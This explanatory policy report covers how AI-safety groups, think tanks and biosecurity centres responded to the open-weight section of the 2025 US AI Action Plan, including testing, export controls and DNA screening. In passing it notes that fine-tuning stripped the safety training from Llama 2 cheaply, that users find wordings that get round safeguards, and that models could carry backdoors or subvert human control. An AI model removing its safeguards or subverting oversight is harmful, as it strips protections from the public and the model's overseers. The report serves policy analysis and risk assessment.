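# How AI-risk organizations answered the 2025 US AI Action Plan's support for open-weight models

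## What the plan says about open-weight models

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a set of AI policy recommendations for the federal government. In one of the plan's thirty sections, "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", the White House promised support for AI models that anyone can download and modify. Some organizations that work on AI risk accepted this endorsement and asked for testing alongside it, some wanted the government to promote open models more actively, and some objected that publishing the models would spread dangerous capabilities to people who should not have them.

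Their disagreement depends partly on a few technical facts about what a developer gives away by publishing a model. It also depends on what the section commits the government to do, which is much less than its title suggests.

### What a developer publishes

An AI model uses a very long series of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer trains the model by running it on a vast number of examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs serve the chosen objective. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power to run it has a working copy of the model.

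The developer of a closed model keeps the file containing its weights private. Users send their inputs through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and get only the outputs. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file. Open-source AI, in the stricter use of the term, also requires the code, enough information about the training data, and the legal rights that an outsider would need to study and rebuild the model.

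Many other cases lie between these. The fullest official account is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. It treats openness as a spectrum because a developer can release weights, code, data and documentation separately, with different restrictions on each. Some developers give weights only to vetted researchers, or widen access in stages to allow time for problems to appear. Others publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, although such terms can be hard to enforce.

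Once a model's weights are public, users can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, for a small fraction of the original training cost. A company can adapt a general model to its own documents this way, and a malicious user can train away the refusals that the developer built in. The *Public Safety* chapter of NTIA's report cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its performance. Users also find wordings that get around the safeguards on closed models, but the developer of a closed model can screen what users send and respond to abuse. NTIA judged that these countermeasures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

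Users can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital can process patient records without sending them to an outside company. Running the model locally also prevents the developer from seeing what users do with it, including those who intend harm.

The developer also cannot take the model back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the file, but people who have already downloaded it can share it in other ways. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. A developer who discovers a dangerous capability after publication can warn people or publish a safer successor, but the original stays in circulation. NTIA noted, however, that users tend to run very large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests can reach them.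 Such measures don't reach small models that fit on a private computer.

### Federal policy before the plan

NTIA wrote its report because President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety required it. According to *The White House's plan for open models*, a commentary by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, the order contained little about open models. It only required them, like other models, to be tested before release if their training had used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.

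The agency opened a consultation in February 2024 and received 332 comments. Its report covered only what the order called dual-use foundation models. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Such tasks include helping a non-expert build a biological weapon and automating the search for software flaws to attack.

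NTIA assessed the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights, meaning the risk beyond what closed models, search engines and other tools already make possible. By that standard, the agency found little to justify restrictions in 2024. It wrote in its public-safety chapter that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than a person could get from the internet. The agency expected that later models might change this judgement.

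*Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the policy section of NTIA's report, considers three options: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the field and building the capacity to respond, or accepting and promoting openness. It recommends monitoring. The government should not restrict open weights "at this time", but it should keep the option of doing so for certain classes of model. According to an NTIA fact sheet (2024), officials would gather evidence and maintain indicators for particular risks, set thresholds at which an indicator signals a need to change policy, and then act, if necessary by limiting access to models. NTIA also wanted the government to measure how long open models take to match the capabilities of the leading closed ones. That lag is roughly the warning time before a danger that first appears in a closed model reaches the public in downloadable form, some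 months later.

NTIA conceded that, under its scheme, evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after someone had developed or released it. The evidence would still be useful if the model were closed, but if its weights were open, the evidence could come too late to matter for that model. Much of the later argument about the Action Plan goes back to this difficulty.

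President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed his own, which called for an action plan. On 6 February, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), issued on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), invited the public to propose what the plan should contain. Replies were due by 15 March and limited to 15 pages each. "Open source development" was one of about twenty suggested topics, along with risks, national security and export controls. The request contained no specific question about open weights, so a group that left them out of its submission had not declined to answer one.

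In April the White House (2025) announced that it had published "over 10,000" comments. NITRD, the federal office that collected them, lists 10,068 in *Comments Received in Response to* the request, excluding duplicate and non-responsive submissions. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) reported that many respondents, from companies to academic research bodies, praised a strong open-source ecosystem, but this is a reporter's impression and gives no proportions. The number of replies is also a poor guide to opinion, because anyone could write in and a think tank's fifteen pages count the same as a private citizen's paragraph.

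The influence of submissions on the plan is hard to trace because respondents to the request had to agree that the government could reuse their text "without attribution", and the plan credits no submission. When a March proposal resembles a July recommendation, the group that made it may have persuaded the White House, or officials may already have intended to do the same thing.

### The endorsement and its five actions

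The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) covers open models in two paragraphs and five recommended actions. It lists three practical benefits. Startups can use open models flexibly without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and governments with data too sensitive to send to an outside vendor can run the models on their own systems. Academic researchers need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments on it.

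The argument about research is looser than the other two. The White House groups open-source and open-weight models together throughout the section, but a developer can publish a model's weights and keep its training data private. Such a release would serve the startup and the hospital well, but the researcher would get only the weights, and the section describes access to both weights and training data.

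The plan also claims a strategic benefit. Open models "could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research", and the White House concludes that they have "geostrategic value". The plan does not explain the connection, but it is easy to infer. Companies and laboratories build their software and habits around the models they adopt, so the country that supplies those models gains influence over what comes after. The plan therefore says America should have leading open models "founded on American values". The section does not name China, but the rest of the plan makes clear that China is the rival.

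The White House then states that whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", while the government should create "a supportive environment" for open models. Five actions follow:

1. Improve the financial market for compute, the processing power that AI needs. A company that wants large amounts of it must often sign a long contract with one of the big cloud providers, which few academics and startups can afford. The White House wants something closer to a commodity market, where buyers could pay the going price for immediate use or fix a price now for later delivery.
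2. Work with technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme at the National Science Foundation.
3. Lay the foundations for a "lean and sustainable" NAIRR that can go on connecting researchers and teachers to such resources.
4. Publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, led by OSTP, to guide federal spending on AI research.
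5. Have NTIA convene meetings to help spread open-source and open-weight models among small and medium-sized businesses.

Only the fifth action mentions open models. The others would make computing and research materials easier to get, which should help people who build or study open models but would help a startup with a closed product just as much. The second action, as worded, would cover a company that contributed to the NAIRR by giving researchers access to a closed model through an API.

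None of the five actions funds a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability of its time) or requires anyone to release one. One action calls for a research plan that might eventually direct money towards open models, but the action itself does not call for such funding. The AI Action Plan also nowhere encourages federal agencies to use open-source AI themselves, as FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) pointed out. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had argued in 2023 for encouraging such use, saying that federal purchases could sustain open technology that struggles to find a market.

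The plan's section on open-weight models sets no conditions on release. It does not require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, set a capability level above which weights should stay private, or require developers to tell the government about an upcoming release. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government, not the private sector.

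The plan's fifth action gives NTIA the job of encouraging adoption, a change from its role in 2024. As the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* noted, NTIA ran the consultation on open weights under Biden. At that time, the agency proposed using thresholds and indicators to watch for risks. The plan neither takes up nor rejects the thresholds.

### The passages on risk

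The plan discusses dangerous capabilities mostly near its end, in separate sections. In the section on frontier models, the White House warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers". It reasons that because America leads in AI, dangers in American models preview what adversaries will soon have.

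The passage does not mention open weights or specify when an evaluation should take place or what should happen if a model does badly. Leaving out the timing is tolerable for a closed model, since the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the service after release. But an evaluation can affect the release of an open-weight model only if it comes first. The passage can be read as covering open models, since a model can be a frontier model however it is distributed, but then it omits the timing on which the evaluation's usefulness depends.

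Two other passages concern Chinese and other foreign systems. In the section on free speech, CAISI is to examine frontier models from China for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. In the section on national security, it is to look for vulnerabilities, backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger) and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, compare their capabilities with those of American systems, and assess how widely foreign AI has spread. These passages do not mention open weights either, but CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

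The plan's biosecurity section would require every institution that receives federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. It adds that this rule needs enforcement and that suppliers should share data to catch suspicious buyers. The section does not mention open weights, but this is the only measure in the group that does not depend on how a model reaches its user. Someone who gets a dangerous design from a downloaded model with its safeguards removed still has to obtain the material. However, the requirement applies only to federally funded institutions, and a private buyer may find a supplier that does not screen.

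The plan's closest thing to a general caveat is in a section on protecting American AI from theft, where the White House writes that government and industry must "balance the dissemination of cutting-edge AI technologies with national security concerns". The recommended action that follows deals with hackers and disloyal insiders, and the plan never mentions open weights or open source outside the section that endorses open models. A reader worried about open models could still interpret the sentence as leaving room for limits on them.

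### The office that would do the testing

Many of the responses concern evaluation, which is part of CAISI's job. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department and began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Before the plan appeared, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the new name and made CAISI the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

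Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a journalistic account from the summer of 2026, credited CAISI with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington but noted that neither AI companies nor other federal agencies are legally required to heed it. A call to "let CAISI evaluate open models" is therefore first of all a request for the developer's cooperation. CAISI's British counterpart had almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* put CAISI's fiscal 2026 budget at $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years.

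The office has changed its name again. In September 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the words "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By November, the office's official page was NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which listed tasks almost identical to Lutnick's. Its independence was by then in some doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. Groups could not have known any of this in July 2025, when they were deciding how much to trust federal evaluation.

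### The organizations that answered

AI-safety groups exist mainly to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, some through research and others through advocacy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, lobbies in Washington. Think tanks and university centres usually treat AI as one subject among several and often come to it from national security or economic policy. Open-source foundations and trade associations are adjacent to this debate but are not AI-risk organizations. FedScoop names the Open Source Initiative, the Mozilla Foundation and the Information Technology Industry Council among those that had wanted more federal emphasis on open source. Their views are useful for judging how far a safety group's support for open models goes.

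The evidence of how these organizations responded is uneven. A submission from March 2025 shows what a group wanted before the plan existed, but it cannot count as a reaction to a text published four months later. A group's general position on AI safety supports only a guess, though sometimes a good one, about its view of open weights. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie reported for Americans for Responsible Innovation that the old institute's core mission would continue with bipartisan support. This indicates the group's interest in federal testing, but not whether it thought developers should publish weights. The same caution applies to the many statements that greeted the plan in July. The plan has thirty sections, so a group could praise the evaluations or attack the passages on state regulation without mentioning the two paragraphs on open models.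 That silence does not show whether the group supported or opposed them.

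## Groups that accepted the endorsement and pressed for evaluation

Many of the AI-risk groups that welcomed the plan in July 2025 praised its sections on testing and did not mention its section on open models. None of them published a full argument for those priorities, but a reader can assemble a strong one from what they wrote before and after the plan's release.

The open-weight section changes little, because developers could already publish their weights and could have kept doing so if officials had dropped it. The evaluation sections promised people and methods to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, and the government had very little of either. Restricting dangerous open models requires those tests too, because officials cannot set a limit based on a dangerous capability until someone can measure it. An advocacy group has limited influence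 with an administration that is sceptical of AI regulation, and on this argument it does better to use that influence to support the testing office than to contest two paragraphs about openness.

The argument fails if the tests come too late to affect a release, or if nobody acts on the results. Some of those who welcomed the plan raised these problems.

### The welcome in July 2025

*Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, published by the newsletter Transformer the same week as the plan, reported that observers had prepared for a plan that ignored AI risk altogether, and that almost everyone its writer talked to was pleasantly surprised. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the plan "cautiously promising". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an advanced-AI think tank, called certain aspects a "step in the right direction".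 Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, was "pretty happy" with a lot of it.

Kleinman's approval was the most guarded. He called the plan "at best a start" and a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. None of the three mentioned open weights in the comments Transformer quoted. The newsletter attributed the good reception to other provisions: research on how models work internally and how to control them, a continued role for CAISI, export controls on chips, screening of synthetic DNA, and the absence of a full ban on state AI laws. It also noted that an "evaluations ecosystem" is useful only if companies have their models evaluated, which no law required.

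In ARI's statement, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, MacKenzie listed seven ARI proposals that the White House had included, among them evaluating models for national security risks and building federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. Carson said the plan would increase oversight while avoiding firm regulation, but he objected to its targeting of states that pass their own AI safeguards. ARI was therefore willing to criticize the plan in public, and it could have objected to the open-weight section too if it had considered that section a serious danger. Its silence is some evidence that the section concerned ARI less than state law did, but ARI may still have mildly approved of the section, mildly disliked it or had no settled view.

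On the day the plan came out, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank that works on the law of advanced AI, published a list of what he liked in it, *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025). He put federal evaluation of frontier models first. He also praised CAISI's work on standards, the recommendations for improving the science of evaluation, and the preparations for AI emergencies, which he thought would make the country more resilient without directly burdening innovation. The other highlights ranged from chip export controls to how courts should handle faked evidence. The open-weight section is not among the ten, but this is weak evidence of Bullock's view, since he could have left it out because he disliked it, thought it harmless, or considered it outside his field.

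One of Bullock's highlights was the plan's emphasis on security at AI laboratories, which he welcomed because China or another rival could steal their model weights and research secrets. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights also gives them to its rivals. Someone can consistently want to secure the weights of dangerous models and let developers publish the rest, but somebody has to decide which models are dangerous. Bullock did not say how that decision should work for a developer who wants to publish.

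The Partnership on AI, which brings together organizations from several sectors to develop guidance on responsible AI, accepted the endorsement most clearly. Its *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* welcomed both the statement that America should have leading open models and the actions meant to give startups and researchers more computing power. It then asked policymakers to keep working out how businesses can adopt open systems safely, with responsibility shared along the "value chain", from the original developer to the companies that adapt a model and those that offer it to customers. Sharing responsibility makes sense for a model that its developer can no longer supervise, since a company that deploys the model can still watch how people use it, although no company is in a position to watch a malicious user who runs a private copy.

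The Partnership on AI also wanted an independent assurance ecosystem, in which outside experts would check private AI systems for safety, security and reliability. It argued that these checks would serve the White House's goal of AI adoption, because customers adopt technology more readily when they can trust it. The group did not ask for testing before developers publish model weights.

### Mowshowitz on the five actions

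Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter and speaks for no organization, reviewed the whole plan in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, including each of the five actions in the open-weight section. He called the first three, which concern computing power and research access, "purely good". He was indifferent to the fourth because it only commits the government to publish another plan.

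He had doubts about the fifth action, NTIA's meetings to spread open models among smaller businesses, and found its wording ambiguous. If officials meant to help small firms use AI, with an emphasis on open models, he supported the action, though he would have liked similar help with closed models. If they meant to persuade firms to choose open models over closed ones, he thought it was a mistake and questioned whether the government should intervene in such choices at all.

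Mowshowitz gave two reasons. He thought most small businesses would do better with closed models because closed models are better. He also argued that China is much more competitive in open models than in closed ones, so a firm that leaves OpenAI, Google or Anthropic for an open model might later switch to a Chinese one such as DeepSeek or Kimi. The first reason does not settle the matter for every firm, since some cannot send their data to an outside provider. The second is harder for the White House to dismiss, because the plan justifies open models partly by the influence they would bring America, and Mowshowitz argued that the same policy could bring customers to Chinese developers.

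Mowshowitz also disputed the White House's hope for open models "founded on American values". He wrote that once a developer publishes a model, other people can modify it, so the developer cannot guarantee that it keeps its values, stays aligned with its makers' intentions or resists misuse. He is right about what the developer can guarantee, but the White House could reply that most businesses will use a model more or less as they find it, and that the default behaviour of a popular American model matters even if a few users change it. That reply works for political slant or factual reliability, where ordinary use matters most, but is much weaker for weapons, because a single modified copy could do the damage.

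He was far more enthusiastic about the section on testing frontier models for national security risks, which he called "excellent". But he asked how officials would ensure they could test a model before its release, and what they would do if they found a risk. He did not address whether testing can work at all for a model whose weights are already public.

At the end of his review, he said he was worried about how the plan worded its rules on ideological bias in AI that the government buys and its pressure on state regulation. He did not include the part about steering businesses towards open models. He thought the fifth action might be mistaken but still considered the plan helpful overall. This is the closest any of these reviewers came to stating the trade-off openly.

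### What four groups had asked for in March

METR, a research nonprofit, tests AI systems for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, typically before their release. In its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), METR asked the government to have NIST lead the writing of narrow, formal standards for how and when developers should measure such capabilities. METR wanted the standards to cover cyberattacks; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; and capabilities that make an AI system harder to manage, such as working alone for long periods, automating AI research and subverting human control.

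METR described one method of measurement, the uplift experiment. Some participants attempt steps of a dangerous task with the help of an AI system, while others attempt the same steps with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference in their success, and a standard can set a threshold for it. Such an experiment would quantify the marginal risk that NTIA had tried to judge in 2024.

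METR also advised the government to prepare stronger measures in case they became necessary. These could require developers to report very large training runs, submit their safety plans to outside review, or meet security requirements that rise with a model's capabilities. METR listed "deployment limitations" among the tools officials might want for dangerous systems, but did not say whether these would include a limit on publishing weights.

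METR's only direct reference to open release comes in a passage about the theft of model weights. A developer whose weights are secure can publish them, share them with trusted partners, use them only internally or not at all. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses that choice. METR treated open release as one of several legitimate options, without recommending or opposing it.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonpartisan think tank, proposed the most detailed system of federal testing. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for an "AI Center of Excellence" inside NIST, possibly a restructured AI Safety Institute, to run public and classified evaluations. The National Security Agency would develop classified tests of cyber capabilities, and the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons would do the same for nuclear and radiological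 capabilities. Where appropriate, developers would agree to give evaluators early access to their models. IAPS also wanted guidance that protects outside researchers from liability when they test AI systems in good faith.

Early access would have settled when models are evaluated, a question that the White House's final plan leaves open and that matters most for open-weight models. IAPS did not connect early access to open-weight models. It mentioned open source only in passing, saying that federal research could fill gaps that companies overlook or that open-source developers need filled. It made no request about whether developers should publish weights. After the plan appeared, IAPS staff headed the favourable part of their reaction "A Very Promising Start", and IAPS's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* noted that the White House had taken up several of IAPS's priorities.

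Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) sent the White House 26 recommendations but did not ask for open models to be promoted or restricted. The group wanted a stronger AI Safety Institute that would regularly report to the White House on the risks of new models. It suggested that the institute examine foreign models such as DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to judge how far ahead America was. It did not discuss the fact that anyone could download R1.

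Two of ARI's recommendations would nevertheless affect open models. One would require government contractors that develop state-of-the-art models to demonstrate "robust safeguards" against the creation of weapons of mass destruction. ARI suggested using test questions that Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety had developed. If officials took "robust" to mean safeguards must survive a user's fine-tuning, the requirement could keep a contractor from publishing its best model. ARI did not say whether it meant this, and MacKenzie did not repeat the proposal when he welcomed the plan in July.

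ARI's other recommendation was that cloud providers check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, with stricter checks for riskier customers. It argued that large-scale hacking and scamming depend on running thousands of copies of a model at once, while designing a virus does not. Criminals who download an open model still need somewhere to run all those copies, so identity checks could hinder them even though the developer has lost control of the weights, but would do little against someone who needs only one copy.

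The Future of Life Institute was the only one of the four to ask explicitly for a limit on open release. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Jason Van Beek (2025) called for an end to the "free giveaway" of American frontier AI to adversaries and proposed export controls on a small category of models. NIST or a similar body would choose the models, considering threat assessments from the intelligence agencies and whether the models could enable catastrophic cyberattacks or help terrorists develop biological weapons. He conceded that open-sourcing can help research around the world, but he wanted no "open-source exception" for these models. Because anyone abroad can download publicly posted weights, export controls without that exception would in practice forbid developers to publish the weights of any covered model.

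Van Beek did not expect licence terms to stop foreign agents from misusing a published model, so also wanted controls in the chips. Chips that run the restricted models would need regular permission from an authorized server and would switch themselves off without it. This could in principle restrict the use of a leaked model, since anyone with the weights still needs hardware to run it. It would not affect chips that manufacturers had already sold without the mechanism or chips from countries that refuse to require it. Van Beek also asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control and for an automatic off-switch in all advanced AI.

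FLI did not repeat the call for export controls on open models in its reported welcome of the plan. Shortly before the plan was published, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, listed in *The White House AI Action Plan* what a serious plan should contain. His list included mandatory testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and a shutdown mechanism for all models, but not export controls on open models.

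Despite the omission, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) still supported limits on release. A month after the plan, its newsletter *RAISE-ing the Bar for AI Companies* urged New Yorkers to support a state bill, the RAISE Act. According to the newsletter, the bill would prohibit the largest developers from releasing models that could kill or injure more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This description does not distinguish between open and closed models, but developers would find it harder to show that an open-weight model was safe, because users could remove its safeguards.

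The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded similarly in 2026, when its president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed a new federal order on AI as a step in the right direction and added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*).

### The biosecurity groups

Both biosecurity groups had asked for DNA-order screening before the plan included it. *Public Comment*, which Sarah Carter and Nikki Teran wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), called DNA synthesis a "key bottleneck" between digital designs and biological reality. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens, so it makes no difference whether the customer used an open or a closed model to design it.

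In March, ARI had recommended screening in case a model's safeguards fail, and users of an open model can make them fail. A group can therefore support screening without contradiction, whatever its view of open weights. Screening does not help against cyberattacks, because a person with malicious code doesn't need a supplier of materials.

Customers can also evade the check by ordering fragments of a dangerous sequence from several companies and assembling them afterwards, so that no company sees the whole sequence. Melissa Hopkins described this problem in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. She welcomed the White House's proposal that suppliers share data, and suggested a third-party database that would look for matching fragments without showing suppliers one another's orders. Congress would probably have to pay for it. AI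 could open another gap, because biological AI tools are increasingly able to design molecules that do not exist in nature, as Carter and Teran noted. A supplier who looks only for known threats could miss a new one.

Both groups also wanted the government to test models. NTI asked the White House to elevate the AI Safety Institute, partly because the institute could bring in experts in virology and molecular biology, whom AI companies lacked. It also wanted more research on safeguards for biological AI tools, but its submission does not mention open weights. Hopkins wanted CAISI to focus on pandemics. Leading companies already run many costly biological tests, she wrote, and a government office that copied them might spend its whole budget on lesser dangers. She proposed that CAISI start from the worst outcomes, identify the capabilities that could lead to them, and design tests for those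 capabilities.

Hopkins distinguished general language models from biological AI models, which are trained on data such as genetic sequences. A language model mainly increases the number of people who could make a known pathogen. Some biological models could also make the worst case worse by helping someone design a new pathogen that spreads more easily or evades existing medicines. She thought CAISI should evaluate a very small number of biological models, such as Evo 2, then the largest. Training Evo 2 took about 2.25×10^24 operations, roughly 2 per cent of the 10^26 at which the RAISE Act would begin to apply. A rule that selects models by computing power alone could therefore miss the ones that most worry biologists.

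Unlike most of the people who praised the plan's biosecurity measures, Hopkins commented on the open-weight section itself. She approved of giving researchers more computing power and data, with access to sensitive data depending on who the researcher is. She thought the smaller businesses that the plan encourages to adopt open models would probably use ones without dangerous biological training, but she wanted the government to check this as models improve. She also pointed out that leaving dangerous data out of the training is not enough, because if the model's weights and the data are both public, someone can train the model on the data later.

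In response, she proposed that, before any push to spread open-weight biological models, CAISI should identify the biological datasets that could help someone cause a pandemic and decide who may have access to them. This would not affect AI models for ordinary business use, and it would work better for data that laboratories have yet to produce than for data already on the internet. Separately, she asked for export controls on the weights of a narrow class of biological models that could help create pathogens with pandemic potential. Such controls could limit open release, although she did not discuss how they would apply to a model that its developer wants to publish.

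### Whether praise for the plan extends to open weights

People who commented on both the plan and its open-weight section often judged them differently. In *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, Prithvi Iyer (2025) collected statements from officials, industry associations and advocacy groups the day after the plan's publication. In one, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called the plan a missed opportunity and "highly unbalanced", but counted its promotion of open-source and open-weight systems among its positive elements. Mowshowitz liked the plan but doubted the fifth action. Hopkins praised the biosecurity measures but attached conditions to the spread of open biological models.

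Of the sixteen statements that Iyer quoted, only Jain's and one from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, mention open models. The rest discuss topics such as state laws, civil rights and energy. Because so few groups of any kind mentioned open models, an AI-safety group's silence about them is not unusual.

Mowshowitz attributed the plan's warm reception partly to the "severely lowered expectations" of people worried about AI, who had feared something much worse. Those who called it surprisingly good were comparing it with the plan they had feared, and may still have disagreed with parts of it.

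The Partnership on AI accepted the endorsement, and the Johns Hopkins centre accepted it with conditions. For ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Institute for Law & AI, the record shows only that they welcomed the testing provisions and did not contest the section on open weights. FLI's case is the strongest reason not to assume that such a response means acceptance. The institute had asked the government to forbid the open release of the most dangerous models four months before Kleinman's July comments, which on their own could suggest that it did not object to open models.

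The table gives what each organization wrote or told reporters, with Mowshowitz included as an individual.

| Organization | Date | Words on open weights | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 15 March 2025 | Names open release as one option for a developer with secure weights | Standards for how and when developers measure dangerous capabilities |
| IAPS | 14 March 2025 | Mentions open-source developers' research needs in passing | A federal testing centre with classified evaluations and early access |
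| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 14 March 2025 | None | A stronger AI Safety Institute and weapons safeguards as a condition of federal contracts |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, statement by MacKenzie | July 2025 | None | Federal oversight of frontier models without penalties for state safeguards |
| Future of Life Institute, submission by Van Beek | 14 March 2025 | No "open-source exception" to export controls on the most dangerous models | A moratorium on uncontrollable AI and mandatory off-switches |
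| Future of Life Institute, comments to Transformer | July 2025 | None in the quoted comments | More attention to loss of control |
| Alliance for Secure AI, comments to Transformer | July 2025 | None in the quoted comments | None in the quoted comments |
| Institute for Law & AI, list by Bullock | 23 July 2025 | None | Federal capacity to evaluate and guard against national security risks |
| Partnership on AI | Summer 2025 | Welcomes the section and asks for safe adoption | Independent assurance of private AI systems |
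| NTI, submission by Carter and Teran | March 2025 consultation | None | DNA-synthesis screening and a stronger AI Safety Institute |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, guide by Hopkins | Late July 2025 | Wants data standards before a drive to spread open biological models | Evaluations that put pandemic risks first |
| Mowshowitz (individual) | July 2025 | Approves of three actions and doubts that small firms should prefer open models | Testing before release and a plan for acting on the results |

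## Groups that wanted open models promoted

The White House encouraged open models in July 2025 but set aside no money for them, and some organizations had wanted the government to do more. The Institute for Progress (2025), or IFP, a Washington innovation-policy think tank, had made detailed proposals in a submission dated 15 March. It asked the government to help pay for American open models and to build a team that could quickly work out what a new model meant for national security.

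### Prizes, free hosting and an exception

IFP began its section on open models by writing that some models have "highly offense-favored" capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that the country will need to keep those away from its adversaries. A capability is offense-favored if it helps attackers more than defenders. Finding flaws in software may or may not qualify, because the software's owner can use the same tool to find and fix them first. Designing a new pathogen is a clearer case, because a vaccine can take much longer to develop than an infection takes to spread. IFP wanted the government to actively support models without such capabilities, but it did not list the capabilities or set a threshold for them.

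IFP based its economic argument on ordinary software, citing estimates that open-source software has been worth $8.8 trillion to its users and that startups would spend about 3.5 times as much on software without it. These figures do not measure the value of open AI models, and nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer can read and correct source code. Still, the figures make it plausible that a free model anyone can adapt would save many firms money.

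IFP also considered which customers the government could win for American models. Public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure want a model they can run and control on their own premises, and because they buy slowly, they may stay with the first one they choose. Most other users can switch models easily, and public goods such as open datasets would also help foreign developers. IFP therefore looked for measures that would make American models more reliable, or the first to serve a new use.

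One measure was federal prize competitions. A 2010 law, the America COMPETES Act, lets agency heads offer prizes for reaching a stated goal, so the government risks little money if nobody succeeds. An agency can restrict a prize to Americans and require the winner to publish the model. IFP cited the Vesuvius Challenge, which led to an open model that reads carbonized ancient scrolls from CT scans, and the ARC Prize, which offered $1 million for the first open-source model with human-level abstract reasoning.

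IFP wanted some of the prizes to go to scientific models, in fields such as drug discovery and genomic analysis. Others would reward general-purpose models that were highly reliable, were proven to contain no backdoors, and had little potential for misuse even after publication. To limit misuse, a winning model would need safeguards that survive retraining, or would have to lack the dangerous abilities in the first place. Proving that it had no backdoors would also be difficult, since IFP itself said nobody yet had a reliable way to detect them.

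The scientific prizes carry a risk that IFP did not discuss. A model trained on genomes, such as Evo 2, could fall under IFP's own exception for biotechnology, so an agency offering a prize for open genomic models would have to decide in advance which abilities the winner should not publish.

IFP's other proposal was for the NAIRR pilot to host open models from American researchers, startups and small companies, either free or at a subsidized price. A startup or university laboratory that wants people to try its model has to keep expensive machines available even when hardly anyone is using them. Under this proposal, many little-used models could share the same machines, and an American model would be easier to try than a foreign one.

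### The evaluation team

IFP wanted to reform the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI, to serve as its proposed evaluation team. IFP thought the institute had good technical staff and useful hiring powers but would drift towards writing general guidelines without pressure from the White House. It wanted the Commerce Secretary or the National Security Council to give the institute a national security mission. The institute's staff would study American and adversary models, including weights not yet released, predict the consequences for security, and report directly to the officials responsible. They would also advise on technical details of policy, such as the parameters for export controls.

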